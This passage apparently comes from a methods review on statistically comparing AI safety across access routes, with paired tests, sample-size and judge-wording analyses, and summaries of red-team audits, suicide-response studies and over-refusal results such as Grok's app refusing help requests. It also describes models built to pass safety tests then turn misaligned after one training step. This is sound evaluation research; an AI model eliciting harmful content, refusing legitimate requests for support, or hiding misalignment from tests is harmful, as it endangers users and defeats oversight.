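The developer's system fails on 30 items (10%) and the deployer's on 45 (15%). The 267 items on which the systems agree have no effect on the difference between these rates. If b is the number of items on which only the deployer's system fails, c the number on which only the developer's fails, and n the number of items, the difference is

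d = (b − c) / n = (24 − 9) / 300 = 5 points.

To find the standard error, give each item a value of +1 if only the deployer's system fails, −1 if only the developer's fails, and 0 if they agree. The average of these values is d. Their squares are 1 for every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so the average square is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

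SE = √[(b + c)/n − d²] / √n = √(0.11 − 0.0025) / √300 = 1.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.9, or 1.3 to 8.7 points. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated 10% and 15% as results from separate sets of items would get a standard error of 2.7 points and an interval of −0.3 to 10.3 points, which includes zero.

The gain comes from shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relationship as

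variance when paired = variance when unpaired − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) / n,

where x_A and x_B are the two systems' expected scores on an item. The covariance is positive if both systems tend to find the same items hard. Two endpoints that run the same model should agree on this more than two unrelated models do, so pairing is especially useful for them.

McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 24 to 9 could easily arise by chance. If neither system is more prone to failure, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and b follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and a probability of one half. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

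p = 2 × P(at least 24 heads in 33 tosses) = 0.014.

This is the exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation that is easier to calculate by hand:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 14² / 33 = 5.9,

which corresponds to p = 0.015. With only a handful of disagreements the approximation becomes unreliable, and the exact form takes no more effort on a computer.

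Both forms assume that the items are independent. Safety tests often break this assumption by including several rewordings of one request. Miller shows how much this can matter using DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for questions that share a passage gave 1.34. An evaluator with 300 requests built from 60 basic ideas should likewise allow for requests that share an idea when calculating the standard error. If each item goes to both systems several times, the evaluator should average each system's scores on each item before comparing the systems.

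Testing many harm categories separately also makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent categories and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this across every comparison, including those the user might not have planned to report.

### Choosing the number of items

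Suppose that the evaluator wants to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 15%, with the usual 80% power at the 5% level. If each system receives its own set of items, the number needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / 0.05² ≈ 680.

For a paired test, let B be the share of items on which only the deployer's system fails and C the share on which only the developer's fails. The formula becomes

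n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(B + C) − (B − C)²] / (B − C)².

With B = 8% and C = 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1075 / 0.0025, or about 340 shared items. The evaluator collects 680 answers in total instead of 1,360. The exact McNemar test is slightly conservative, so adding a few dozen items is sensible.

The saving depends on how often the systems disagree, even when their failure rates stay at 10% and 15%:

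| Only the deployer's system fails | Only the developer's system fails | Shared items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |
| 8% | 3% | about 340 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | about 680 |

In the last row, the systems' failures are unrelated, and the paired test needs as many items as the unpaired test needs for each system. Few evaluators will know the disagreement rates in advance. A pilot with 100 items gives a rough estimate, which the evaluator can use to fix the number of items before the main test. The pilot items should not count towards the result.

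### Testing whether two systems are equivalent

Finding no significant difference in a small test does not show that a deployer's product is as safe as the developer's. Suppose a deployer runs 60 items through both systems, and its own system alone fails on five while the developer's alone fails on two. The exact test gives p = 0.45, but the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about −4 to 14 percentage points. The result is compatible both with no difference and with the deployer's product failing on 13% more of the requests. A test this small would miss most differences worth worrying about, so a deployer could get a reassuring result by testing as few items as possible.

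To claim that the two systems are equivalent, the evaluator has to rule out differences as large as the margin. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one for whether the deployer's system is worse by at least the margin and one for whether it is better by at least the margin. If the evaluator can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the systems count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Someone who only needs to know that the deployer's product is not worse by the margin or more can run the first test alone.

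Showing that two systems are equivalent usually takes more data than finding a difference between them. If the systems have the same true failure rate and disagree on 11% of items, an equivalence test needs about 380 items to reach 80% power with a margin of five percentage points, and about 2,350 with a margin of two.

Gringras set a margin of two points in advance because that seemed the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. The main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, with each model answering directly and through three scaffolds. Across all models and benchmarks, ReAct changed measured safety by −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to −0.2. The interval excludes zero, so the loss is statistically significant, which is possible for a difference this small because the sample is so large. ReAct and direct answering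 still count as equivalent, because the 90% interval, from −1.19 to −0.30, lies well inside the margin.

Whether the loss is too small to matter in practice depends on that standard. A loss of 0.8 points means about one more unsafe answer in every 133, or 7,500 in a million requests. A fixed margin also allows a larger relative increase in failures when failures are rare. With enough test items, a product that fails on 2% of requests could pass a two-point margin against one that fails on 0.5%, though its users would see four times as many failures. For rare and serious harms, the evaluator should set the margin as a ratio or use a much smaller margin in points.

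ReAct's effect on one benchmark was also larger than the average across benchmarks. It lowered the score by 5.2 points on the combined XSTest and OR-Bench benchmark, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look suspicious. Even the favourable end of the 90% interval was a loss of 4.1 points. This benchmark supplied 500 of the 2,617 items, so the loss lowered the overall score by only about one point. ReAct was equivalent to direct use on each of the other three benchmarks. A deployer that relied on the overall result could miss the loss on the only benchmark that tests refusals, which is probably the one it cares about most.

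The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately, and combines the answers. It had a larger overall effect, lowering measured safety by 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one more unsafe answer in every 14. Part of the loss probably came from how the test worked, because splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options from the parts. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of items, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

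On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same items. An evaluator should therefore set a margin for each kind of harm and test the exact model version the deployer uses.

The study has weaknesses. It compares ways of using a model, not two companies' endpoints, and the scaffolds are simple versions written for the experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 helped write much of the testing software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus's results, the effect of ReAct shrinks to −0.5 points and is no longer significant, while the effect of map-reduce is still −5.6 points. The finding about map-reduce is much better supported than the small loss with ReAct.

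### One Gemini name through two routes

In June 2026, a single researcher ran a paired test of Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview. The researcher sent 100 harmful requests at the same time through Google's API and through OpenRouter, with the same instructions and sampling settings. Google's platform blocked one request outright, leaving 99 answers from its API. Eleven models from different developers then graded the answers. By the panel's median, the model gave harmful help on 57% of requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google's API.

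A cruder measure made the gap look larger. A program searched each answer for a fixed label marking it as an acceptance or a refusal. Every answer from OpenRouter had the label, but 84 of Google's were ordinary prose without it, and the program counted none of those as harmful. It therefore put Google's rate at 6% instead of the panel's 12%. This made OpenRouter's rate look almost ten times as high as Google's, when the panel's results put it at less than five times as high.

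On the cruder measure, only the OpenRouter route complied on 51 requests, and there were none on which only Google's did. The exact McNemar test puts the probability of such a split arising by chance at about one in 10¹⁵. That rules out chance, but the scoring program may account for part of the one-sidedness. If Google's route had given a harmful answer in prose where OpenRouter's refused, the program would have recorded both answers as safe. The panel's 45-point gap is still far too large for the missing labels to explain.

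The researcher also sent the requests through the OpenRouter route twice and compared the two runs. Among the 83 requests with a usable answer both times, the runs disagreed on 18, nine in each direction. This control is worth copying in any paired test, because a harness that treated one side differently would probably produce an uneven split in this comparison too.

Turning off Google's adjustable safety filters left its rate about the same, so they were probably not the cause. The researcher then used an OpenRouter feature that fixes which of Google's two services, Vertex AI or AI Studio, handles a request. On the cruder measure, the rates were 27% and 2%, although both services returned the same version name. Only OpenRouter's labels identify the two services, and outsiders cannot see what OpenRouter forwards to them. The difference could come from hidden instructions, other settings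 or different weights.

The OpenRouter route also changed over time. Under one dated version name, its rate on the cruder measure was 57% in the first two runs, then 35%, 39% and finally 19%, all within twelve days. Two tests of this same route, one at the start of that period and one at the end, would have differed by 38 points.

The test shows that systems with the same name can differ greatly in safety behaviour. It does not show how common this is, since it covers one model, one intermediary and 100 requests, with a single answer to each request in the main runs. One person designed it and checked the scoring by hand on only 32 answers. The large gap between routes appeared again three days after the first run, so that finding is more reliable than the exact rates or path of the decline.

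### How the judge's wording changes the result

A model that reads whole answers avoids the fault in the label-counting program, but its judgements depend on how the evaluator words its instructions. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected answers from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a test of harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the instructions.

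The instructions deliberately differed in whether they asked for a verdict on each claim in an answer or one overall verdict, and in whether they told the judge that it was an expert. But simple rewording mattered more than either difference. Three versions that all told the judge it was an expert and asked for a verdict on each claim gave DeepSeek V3 rates of 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%.

Giving the judge the same instructions for both systems keeps the comparison even-handed, but the size of the difference still depends on which version of the instructions is used. In Zhang's results, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 was 10.1 points under one version and 32.3 under another. The order can also change. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Two endpoints for the same model probably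 write more similar answers than two different models do, so a strict judge should affect their results more equally, though this is less certain if one company's instructions to the model change the style of its answers.

Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate changed by 39.6 points between versions. In every other category it changed by 5.4 points or less. It may often be unclear whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. An evaluator can reduce this problem by writing a precise rule for disputed categories or reporting them separately.

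Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which version was most accurate. It also used one judge for the main analysis and one answer to each request. Within those limits, it gives evaluators a good reason to save every answer. They can then rescore the answers under several sets of instructions, without sending new requests to either system, and report how much the gap changes.

People should also check some of the judge's labels. In the example with 300 items, reading the 33 pairs on which the systems disagree would take an hour or two and would cover every item that affects the result. They also need to read a random sample of the other pairs, because checking only the disagreements can remove false ones but cannot find any the judge missed.

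### Separating the sources of variation

A difference between two systems can vary for four reasons, and each needs a different kind of repetition:

| Source | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampling:** a system answers the same item differently each time | Send the same items to one system again on the same day | More answers to each item |
| **Items:** the gap is larger on some requests than on others | Compare the average gap from item to item | More items, from more varied sources |
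| **Days:** one system changes, or its servers behave differently | Repeat the same items on other days | More days |
| **Judge:** other instructions would produce other labels | Rescore the same answers under other instructions | More versions, checked against human labels |

If the four sources are independent, the uncertainty in the average gap is roughly

SE² = V_item/n + V_sampling/(nK) + V_day/D + V_judge/J,

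where each V is the variance from that source, n is the number of items, K the number of answers to each item from each system, D the number of days and J the number of versions of the judge's instructions. Adding items reduces only the first two terms. A test with 10,000 items on one day and one set of judging instructions can have a very narrow interval that says nothing about either of the last two.

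In the two-route test, the OpenRouter route's total was 57% in both the first and second runs, but its result changed on 36 of the 100 requests, 18 in each direction. Sampling variation therefore made individual results unreliable even though the total was stable. The later decline of 38 percentage points was more than sampling noise, because with 36 changes among 100 requests, the standard error of the difference between two runs is √36/100, or six points.

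Asking for several answers to each item helps more in a paired test than in a test of one system. Miller considers a case where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. For a single system, collecting four answers per item instead of one halves the variance of the score. More answers can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of items. But if two systems have the same chance of success on each item, the choice of items cancels out of the difference between their scores. Collecting four answers per item then cuts the variance of that difference to a quarter, as much as using four times as many items would.

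Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling variation, unless the purpose is to study the system at that temperature. In one of his examples, the change raises a model's expected score from 67% to 75% even though its weights stay the same. If users get answers at a higher temperature, the test should use that temperature too.

Variation between days can matter more than the number of items. In the example with 300 items, the standard error from items and sampling was 1.9 points. Suppose that the true gap also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of three points. The total standard error is then

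- 3.5 points with 300 items on one day,
- 3.1 points with 1,200 items on one day, and
- 2.4 points with 75 items on each of four days.

Spreading the original 300 items over four days reduces the uncertainty more than quadrupling the number of items does, and it requires no additional requests. But to estimate the variation between days, the evaluator has to repeat at least some items every day. Four days also give only a rough estimate, so an interval based on the four daily averages needs a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96.

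The formula assumes that daily results vary randomly around a stable average, which is wrong if a system has changed permanently. The five rates for the OpenRouter route average 41%, but that figure describes neither the first run nor the last. When results move steadily in one direction or jump on a particular date, the evaluator should report each day separately, check the change logs, and analyse the periods before and after the change as comparisons of different systems.

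## What comparisons of safety across access routes have found

Most studies of safety across access routes compare a developer's own chat product with its programming interface, or API. Outside deployers usually build on the API, so these studies show how the model behaves before a deployer adds its own instructions and filters, but not how the finished product behaves. The evidence about finished products is older and more limited.

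### How often each route gives harmful answers

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (*Online Harms AI Audit*, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in May and June 2026 against six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online-safety bill, including incitement to violence and encouraging children to harm themselves. For each of ten harmful goals, a separate model played a determined attacker in three English and three French conversations with each system, each up to 20 turns long. This gave 60 valid conversations per system.

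A judge model rated how convincing and how specific each answer was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the ratings as

score = (1 − refused) × (convincing + specific − 2) / 8,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An attack succeeded if any answer scored at least 0.75, which takes two ratings of 4, or a 5 and a 3. The counts below follow from the rates for each language:

| System | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks on the chat product |
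|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Meta AI | No public API | 3 of 60 (5%) |

Steel and colleagues wanted to measure how much safety the consumer product adds. Only ChatGPT showed a clear gain, of 23 percentage points, but its app never ran the model they tested through the API. Gemini's and Claude's chat products did slightly worse than their APIs, by three conversations each, which could easily be chance. When the attacker repeated an attempt with the same goal, language and access route, the outcome differed between attempts in 27% of cases.

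The gain for ChatGPT also depended on the type of harm. Attacks seeking help with fake intimate images succeeded in all six conversations through both routes.

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, which used single questions instead of long conversations. From 9 to 11 March 2026, the researchers asked five models 30 questions about suicide, putting each question to each model 100 times through the app and 100 times through an API, for 30,000 replies. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. A classifier recorded whether each reply answered the question directly, and its labels matched those of human coders on 96% of a sample.

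API replies were direct 77% of the time, compared with 62% of the time in the apps. The gap was wider for riskier questions. For the six questions that clinicians rated very high risk, 24.8% of API replies were direct, compared with 4.6% of app replies. For the five rated high risk, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%.

Gemini was the exception and gave direct replies more often in the app (77%) than through the API (71%). The pattern also reversed for ChatGPT on the six riskiest questions, where its app gave 35 direct replies out of 600 and its API gave one.

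In the study's main statistical model, the odds of a direct reply in the app were 0.09 times the odds through the API, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.10. That interval is probably too narrow for generalising to other questions, because the model assumes that the route has the same effect on every question, and the effect varied widely. Claude always answered one very-high-risk question through the API but never in the app, while it always answered three of the five high-risk questions through both routes. Repeating each question 100 times gives a precise result for these 30 questions, only 11 of which carry a high or very high risk.

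### Results that point in opposite directions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories. A model played a trusting user in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with 14 conversations for each combination of GPT-4o or GPT-5 and access route. Research assistants scored every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help.

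GPT-4o was safer in the chat product than through the API. Its average score for harmful behaviour was 7.4 in the chat product and 12.7 through the API, and the chat product referred users to help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 scored 2.3 in the chat product and 2.0 through the API. If the two sets of conversations are treated as independent, the GPT-4o difference is about 2.7 standard errors and the GPT-5 difference is less than half a standard error. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that the access route mattered for GPT-4o, but little evidence that it mattered for GPT-5.

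Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, conclude that chat products moderate answers more than APIs do. During one week in October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes. Three judges then decided which of the two answers was more moderated, if either was:

| Judge | Gemini: chat product more moderated / API more moderated | ChatGPT: chat product more moderated / API more moderated |
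|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers, working together | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

All three judges lean the same way, but the first two only weakly. Under the exact McNemar test, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time. The human judgements are even less conclusive. Only Claude's results are unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude agreed with the human judges on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

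A separate classifier, which labelled each answer on its own, gave the opposite result for Gemini. It marked 89% of answers from Gemini's API as moderated, compared with 78% of those from the chat product. For ChatGPT, it marked 26% of API answers and 86% of chat answers. Lipphardt and colleagues combine the two models and report 58% for APIs and 82% for chat products, which hides the higher rate for Gemini's API.

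The judges may have been reacting partly to style. ChatGPT's answers were almost twice as long in the chat product as through the API, while Gemini's were a third longer through the API. In 54% of the cases where judges disagreed most, the answers combined real information with warnings, which some judges counted as moderation and others as responsible advice.

Changing one setting can also reverse the order of the access routes. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. Through each route, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 answers within a week.

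With search off, the API was more accurate on SafetyBench, at 88.5% against 85.9% for the chat product. With search on, the chat product was more accurate, at 84.4% against 80.6%. On BBQ, the API scored two or three points higher with search on or off. The paper says its odds ratio of 0.53 for SafetyBench without search means the chat product was about half as likely to be correct. However, the ratio means that the odds of a correct answer were about half as high, and the accuracy figures differ by less than three points.

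Repeating the questions showed how much of the difference between routes was ordinary variation. On SafetyBench without search, two answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time when both came from the API, 8.2% when both came from the chat product, and 10.3% when one came from each. The route added some disagreement, but asking each question only once per route would have made much of the chat product's own inconsistency look like an effect of the route.

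### Whether both routes ran the same model

A comparison of routes can show what the chat product adds only if both routes run the same model version. The studies differ in how well they established this:

| Study | Model tested through the API | Model in the chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and colleagues: Claude | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Steel and colleagues: Gemini | 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash 60% of the time, 3.1 Flash Lite 40% |
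| Steel and colleagues: ChatGPT | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time, GPT-5.5 7% |
| Cantor and colleagues | Five named models | The same five names |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Aliases that OpenAI says follow the models in ChatGPT | GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | The same names |
| Encarnación and colleagues | An alias for GPT-5.3 Instant | The default for users who are not logged in, GPT-5.3 Instant |

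The best match between access routes is Claude in the Canadian audit, where the routes differed by only three conversations. ChatGPT had the worst match and the largest gap in that audit. Steel and colleagues chose GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities lie between those of the two models in the app, but its safety may not lie between theirs. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the app's safeguards from that of the model.

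ChatGPT's behaviour casts doubt on other studies that matched models by name. Encarnación and colleagues used the model that was ChatGPT's default for logged-out users, while Steel and colleagues found that a free account mostly received the smaller GPT-5.3-mini. The accounts and dates differed, so Encarnación and colleagues may have matched the model correctly, but the default model's name is not strong evidence that they did. The name "GPT-5" is especially weak evidence because ChatGPT's router could choose among several versions.

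Results from the same alias can also change between tests. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with an earlier benchmark's results from mid-August, using the same 14 conversation starters and the same model as judge. In August, harmful behaviour scored about ten times as high as helpful behaviour. By October, helpful behaviour scored much higher than harmful behaviour. This change was much larger than the difference between GPT-5's two routes.

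Even a small update can change the result for a single type of harm. When Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash during the Canadian audit, Steel and colleagues repeated the API tests. The overall attack success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%, but successful attacks in the self-harm category fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those in the cyberbullying category rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

API access may also involve an intermediary. Steel and colleagues used OpenRouter, as did Kirgis and colleagues. One Gemini model gave far more harmful answers through OpenRouter than through Google's own API. Cantor and colleagues used Microsoft Azure for GPT-5.3 and Grok, and Amazon Bedrock for Claude and Llama. They checked some of the Bedrock replies against Anthropic's own API and found no sign that Bedrock added filtering. Azure normally filters content by default, so its filtering could explain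 some of the caution they measured for GPT-5.3 and Grok.

This makes the suicide study more relevant to outside deployers, because many of them use the same cloud services. But it also means the study compares a developer's app with a host's endpoint, and the difference between those is not quite the same as the protection the app adds to the developer's own API.

### Why chat products and APIs behave differently

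System prompts, the instructions a developer adds to its chat app, are one likely cause of the difference between app and API results. According to Cantor and colleagues, Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their chat apps, while OpenAI and Meta do not. Anthropic's prompt does not apply to its API, so Claude runs there without a system prompt unless the deployer writes one. On the six riskiest suicide questions, Claude's app gave no direct replies out of 600, while its API gave 289. A researcher could test this cause by sending the same questions through the API with the published prompt. If the direct replies mostly disappeared, the prompt would explain most of the gap.

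Filters can also make safety results differ between access routes. Meta AI's filter blocked 87% of the conversations in the Canadian audit. In AIR-BENCH Live (July 2026), a safety benchmark, two models got perfect scores because blocks stopped the requests before the models answered. A customer who reached the same model without the block could not rely on its score, because the score does not measure how the model itself would respond.

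How much filtering a deployer inherits depends on the developer and the host. Steel and colleagues report that Google's API for Gemini runs a child-safety classifier by default, whereas OpenAI offers moderation as a separate service that deployers have to call. When Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Gemini as a judge, Google's API blocked every attempt for safety reasons.

Web search changes what the model reads before it answers. Encarnación and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy through both routes, more so through the API. Of the pages that either route cited for a question, only about 4% on average were cited by both. In the suicide study, some replies counted as non-direct only because a search had found nothing, which lowered the app's rate of direct answers even though no safeguard had acted.

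Memory is harder to assess because these studies tried to exclude it. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, Encarnación and colleagues stayed logged out, and Cantor and colleagues switched memory off where they could. Steel and colleagues could not always disable it, but found no reply that referred to an earlier conversation. Ordinary users often have memory turned on. A product that remembers someone's distress could respond more carefully or could deepen an unhealthy attachment, and these tests cannot show which happens more often. Encarnación and colleagues cite an earlier study that found differences between an API and real users' logged-in accounts, but it covered only 13 prompts.

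Chat products can also change models during a conversation. In 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens through the API. If ChatGPT switched models during their tests, that could explain why GPT-4o seemed so much safer in the chat product.

Personas matter most in products that outside companies build. A companion app tells the model to play a friend or partner, and a talking toy might tell it to play an animal. Such instructions can encourage the model to stay in character when a plain assistant would object. Steel and colleagues cite an analysis that found harmful content in more than a quarter of about 17,000 shared conversations with companion chatbots. The chatbots usually played along with sexual or violent messages. The analysis cannot show how much of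 this the personas caused, because it did not include the same messages sent to the same models without personas.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A system that refuses everything would get a perfect score in most of these studies. Meta AI comes closest to such a system. Its low rate of successful attacks depends heavily on a filter that often stopped conversations at a harmless opening message and then locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues counted only harmful answers, and they warn that a product can look safest by being useless. Their result shows that Meta AI was hard to misuse, but not that it was the best at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

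Lipphardt and colleagues had no harmless control questions either. Their set ranged from a request for help with killing a national leader to a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square. Refusals of both count as moderation, even though the first refusal is correct and the second is a failure. Encarnación and colleagues recorded only six refusals in 4,812 answers, too few to compare the routes.

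The suicide study allows a rough check because some of its questions ask for help. The table combines the 11 questions with a high or very high risk, and separately four that ask for advice or resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. It gives the share of direct replies, calculated from the results for each question:

| Model | Riskier questions: API | Riskier questions: app | Requests for help: API | Requests for help: app |
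|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28% | 22% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude | 70% | 28% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini | 38% | 47% | 99% | 98% |
| Grok | 68% | 9% | 100% | 38% |
| Llama | 45% | 17% | 100% | 95% |

Grok's app was the most cautious on the riskier questions. But it never directly answered users who reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, while its API always did. Llama's app was almost as cautious on the riskier questions and still answered 95% of the requests for help. Claude's app answered all of those requests, though it gave far fewer direct replies to the riskier questions than its API did. At least on these questions, a chat product could become more cautious and still answer people who needed support.

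The measure is crude because a non-direct reply can still contain a helpline number, and about two-thirds of the direct replies to riskier questions included a referral to help. Cantor and colleagues did not rate how harmful any reply was. Four questions are too few to estimate a general rate of over-refusal.

An answer can refer someone to a crisis resource and still be harmful. In the Canadian audit, 49 of 84 conversations about self-harm included a crisis resource, and three of those 49 still ended with the harmful content. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether a system gave harmful help, whether it refused a legitimate request, and whether it offered support. The legitimate requests should resemble the harmful ones in subject and wording, because a filter that blocks every mention of suicide might still pass a control test about cooking.

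### Tests of products built by outside companies

In a policy memo about their audit, Steel and colleagues call the API a "thin, permissive floor" that products built on it inherit. That description is reasonable for a deployer that passes requests straight to the model. But they tested no outside products, and a deployer can make the model less safe than the API, for example with a persona or badly written instructions, or safer with a strict filter. In the audit, the developers' own chat products for Gemini and Claude did no better than their APIs, so even a company that knows the model well may not improve on the API's result.

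Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so its chatbots should offer a direct test. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* compared Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot, with ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard. All three gave a suicide hotline number, but only Bing named 988, the US crisis line, and only Bing suggested further resources. The researchers rated Bing medium on empathy and the other two high, and they did not find Bing calm and supportive.

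The published results identify Bing only by its product name. If Bing ran a newer model than ChatGPT 3.5, the differences could come from the model, Microsoft's instructions or Bing's web search. The comparison can help someone choosing between those products at the time, but it does not show whether Microsoft made an OpenAI model safer.

*The Goldilocks Zone*, published in January 2025, has a better design for this purpose. It put the same ten suicide-related queries to the free ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 in the paid ChatGPT, an institution's own GPT-4 on Azure, Gemini and Copilot. The two GPT-4 systems share a model name but have different operators, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the deployment. However, the paper gives an exact version for Gemini but only the name GPT-4 for the two GPT-4 systems. OpenAI released several versions under that name, so a difference between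 the two could still come from different model weights.

Researchers can also build a substitute for the outside product. Kirgis and colleagues describe an earlier study of dialect bias that compared Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with a replica running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A replica helps when nobody outside the company can remove the product's instructions. Unless Rufus runs the same model, the comparison can't separate the effects of Amazon's design choices from those of the difference between the models.

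Tests of many apps at once can also confuse the effects of an app's design with those of its model. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps failed to direct suicidal users to emergency services. The review concludes that safety depends mainly on whether developers deliberately designed a chatbot for clinical use, not on the underlying AI technology. The failure rate is a good reason to worry about such apps, but supporting the conclusion about causes would require comparing apps that use the same model and differ in design. Otherwise, apps designed for clinical use might appear safer because they use better models.

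ChatGPT's own app shows how misleading a missing model version can be. If it had been an outside company's product, advertised as running on GPT-5.3, an evaluator would have found successful attacks in 38% of conversations, against 62% through the API, and might have praised the company's safeguards. Steel and colleagues avoided this mistake because they could record which model the app served. Buyers of a companion app or a talking toy may not have that record. They can still test how often the product gives harmful answers or refuses reasonable requests, but they can't tell whether the deployer or the developer is responsible, or whether another product on the same model would do better.

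Cost is not the main obstacle to better tests. The researchers behind the Canadian audit spent about $42 on API requests, including failed attempts and judging, though they also needed their own server and substantial engineering work. For a similar sum, an evaluator could send the same harmful and harmless requests, in the same week, to an outside product and to the API of the model its deployer claims to use. The comparison would show the deployer's contribution only if the deployer confirmed the model version and kept it unchanged during the test.

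## Recovering a baseline for earlier versions

Testing two systems today shows how they differ now, but customers often want to know whether the deployer's system got worse relative to the developer's after an update. Answering this requires measuring both systems before and after the update, and often nobody took the earlier measurements.

Suppose that a developer's system gave harmful answers to 5% of test requests before an update and 8% afterwards. A deployer's product built on the same model now fails on 12%, and nobody tested it before the update. The current gap of four points does not answer the question, because the deployer's product may have been four points worse all along. Two measurements of the deployer's product would not be enough either. If its rate had risen from 7% to 12%, some of those five points might have come with the developer's new model. Subtracting the developer's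 own change removes the shared part:

extra change = (deployer after − deployer before) − (developer after − developer before).

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. If the deployer's earlier rate were 7%, its extra change would be (12 − 7) − (8 − 5) = 2 percentage points.

Even thorough tests run before an update cannot replace measurements taken after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another paper listed by ICML, proves that passing a fixed set of tests guarantees nothing about how a model will behave after further training. The researchers also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks, then became severely misaligned after one harmless training step. They designed the models to do this, so the result does not show how often ordinary updates cause such changes.

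### The assumption that both sides would have changed alike

The formula relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that both failure rates would have changed by the same amount if nothing had happened on the deployer's side alone. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the assumption is more believable if the two rates moved together in several earlier tests, which an evaluator with no baseline doesn't have.

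"The same amount" can also mean either the same number of percentage points or the same ratio. Suppose that the deployer's earlier rate was 8%. The developer's rate rose by three points, to 1.6 times its earlier level. A three-point rise would have taken the deployer to 11%, so its actual 12% is one point worse than expected. A rise by the same ratio would have taken it to 12.8%, which makes 12% slightly better than expected. An evaluator should choose between points and ratios before seeing the results, or report both.

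The assumption is harder to defend when the developer and deployer update on different dates. In the earlier example, the developer switches to the new version on 10 March and the deployer on 24 March. An evaluator who tests both systems on 1 March and 15 March will see the developer's rate rise by three points while the deployer's stays the same. The formula gives an extra change of −3 points, which looks like an improvement in the deployer's system but only reflects its later update.

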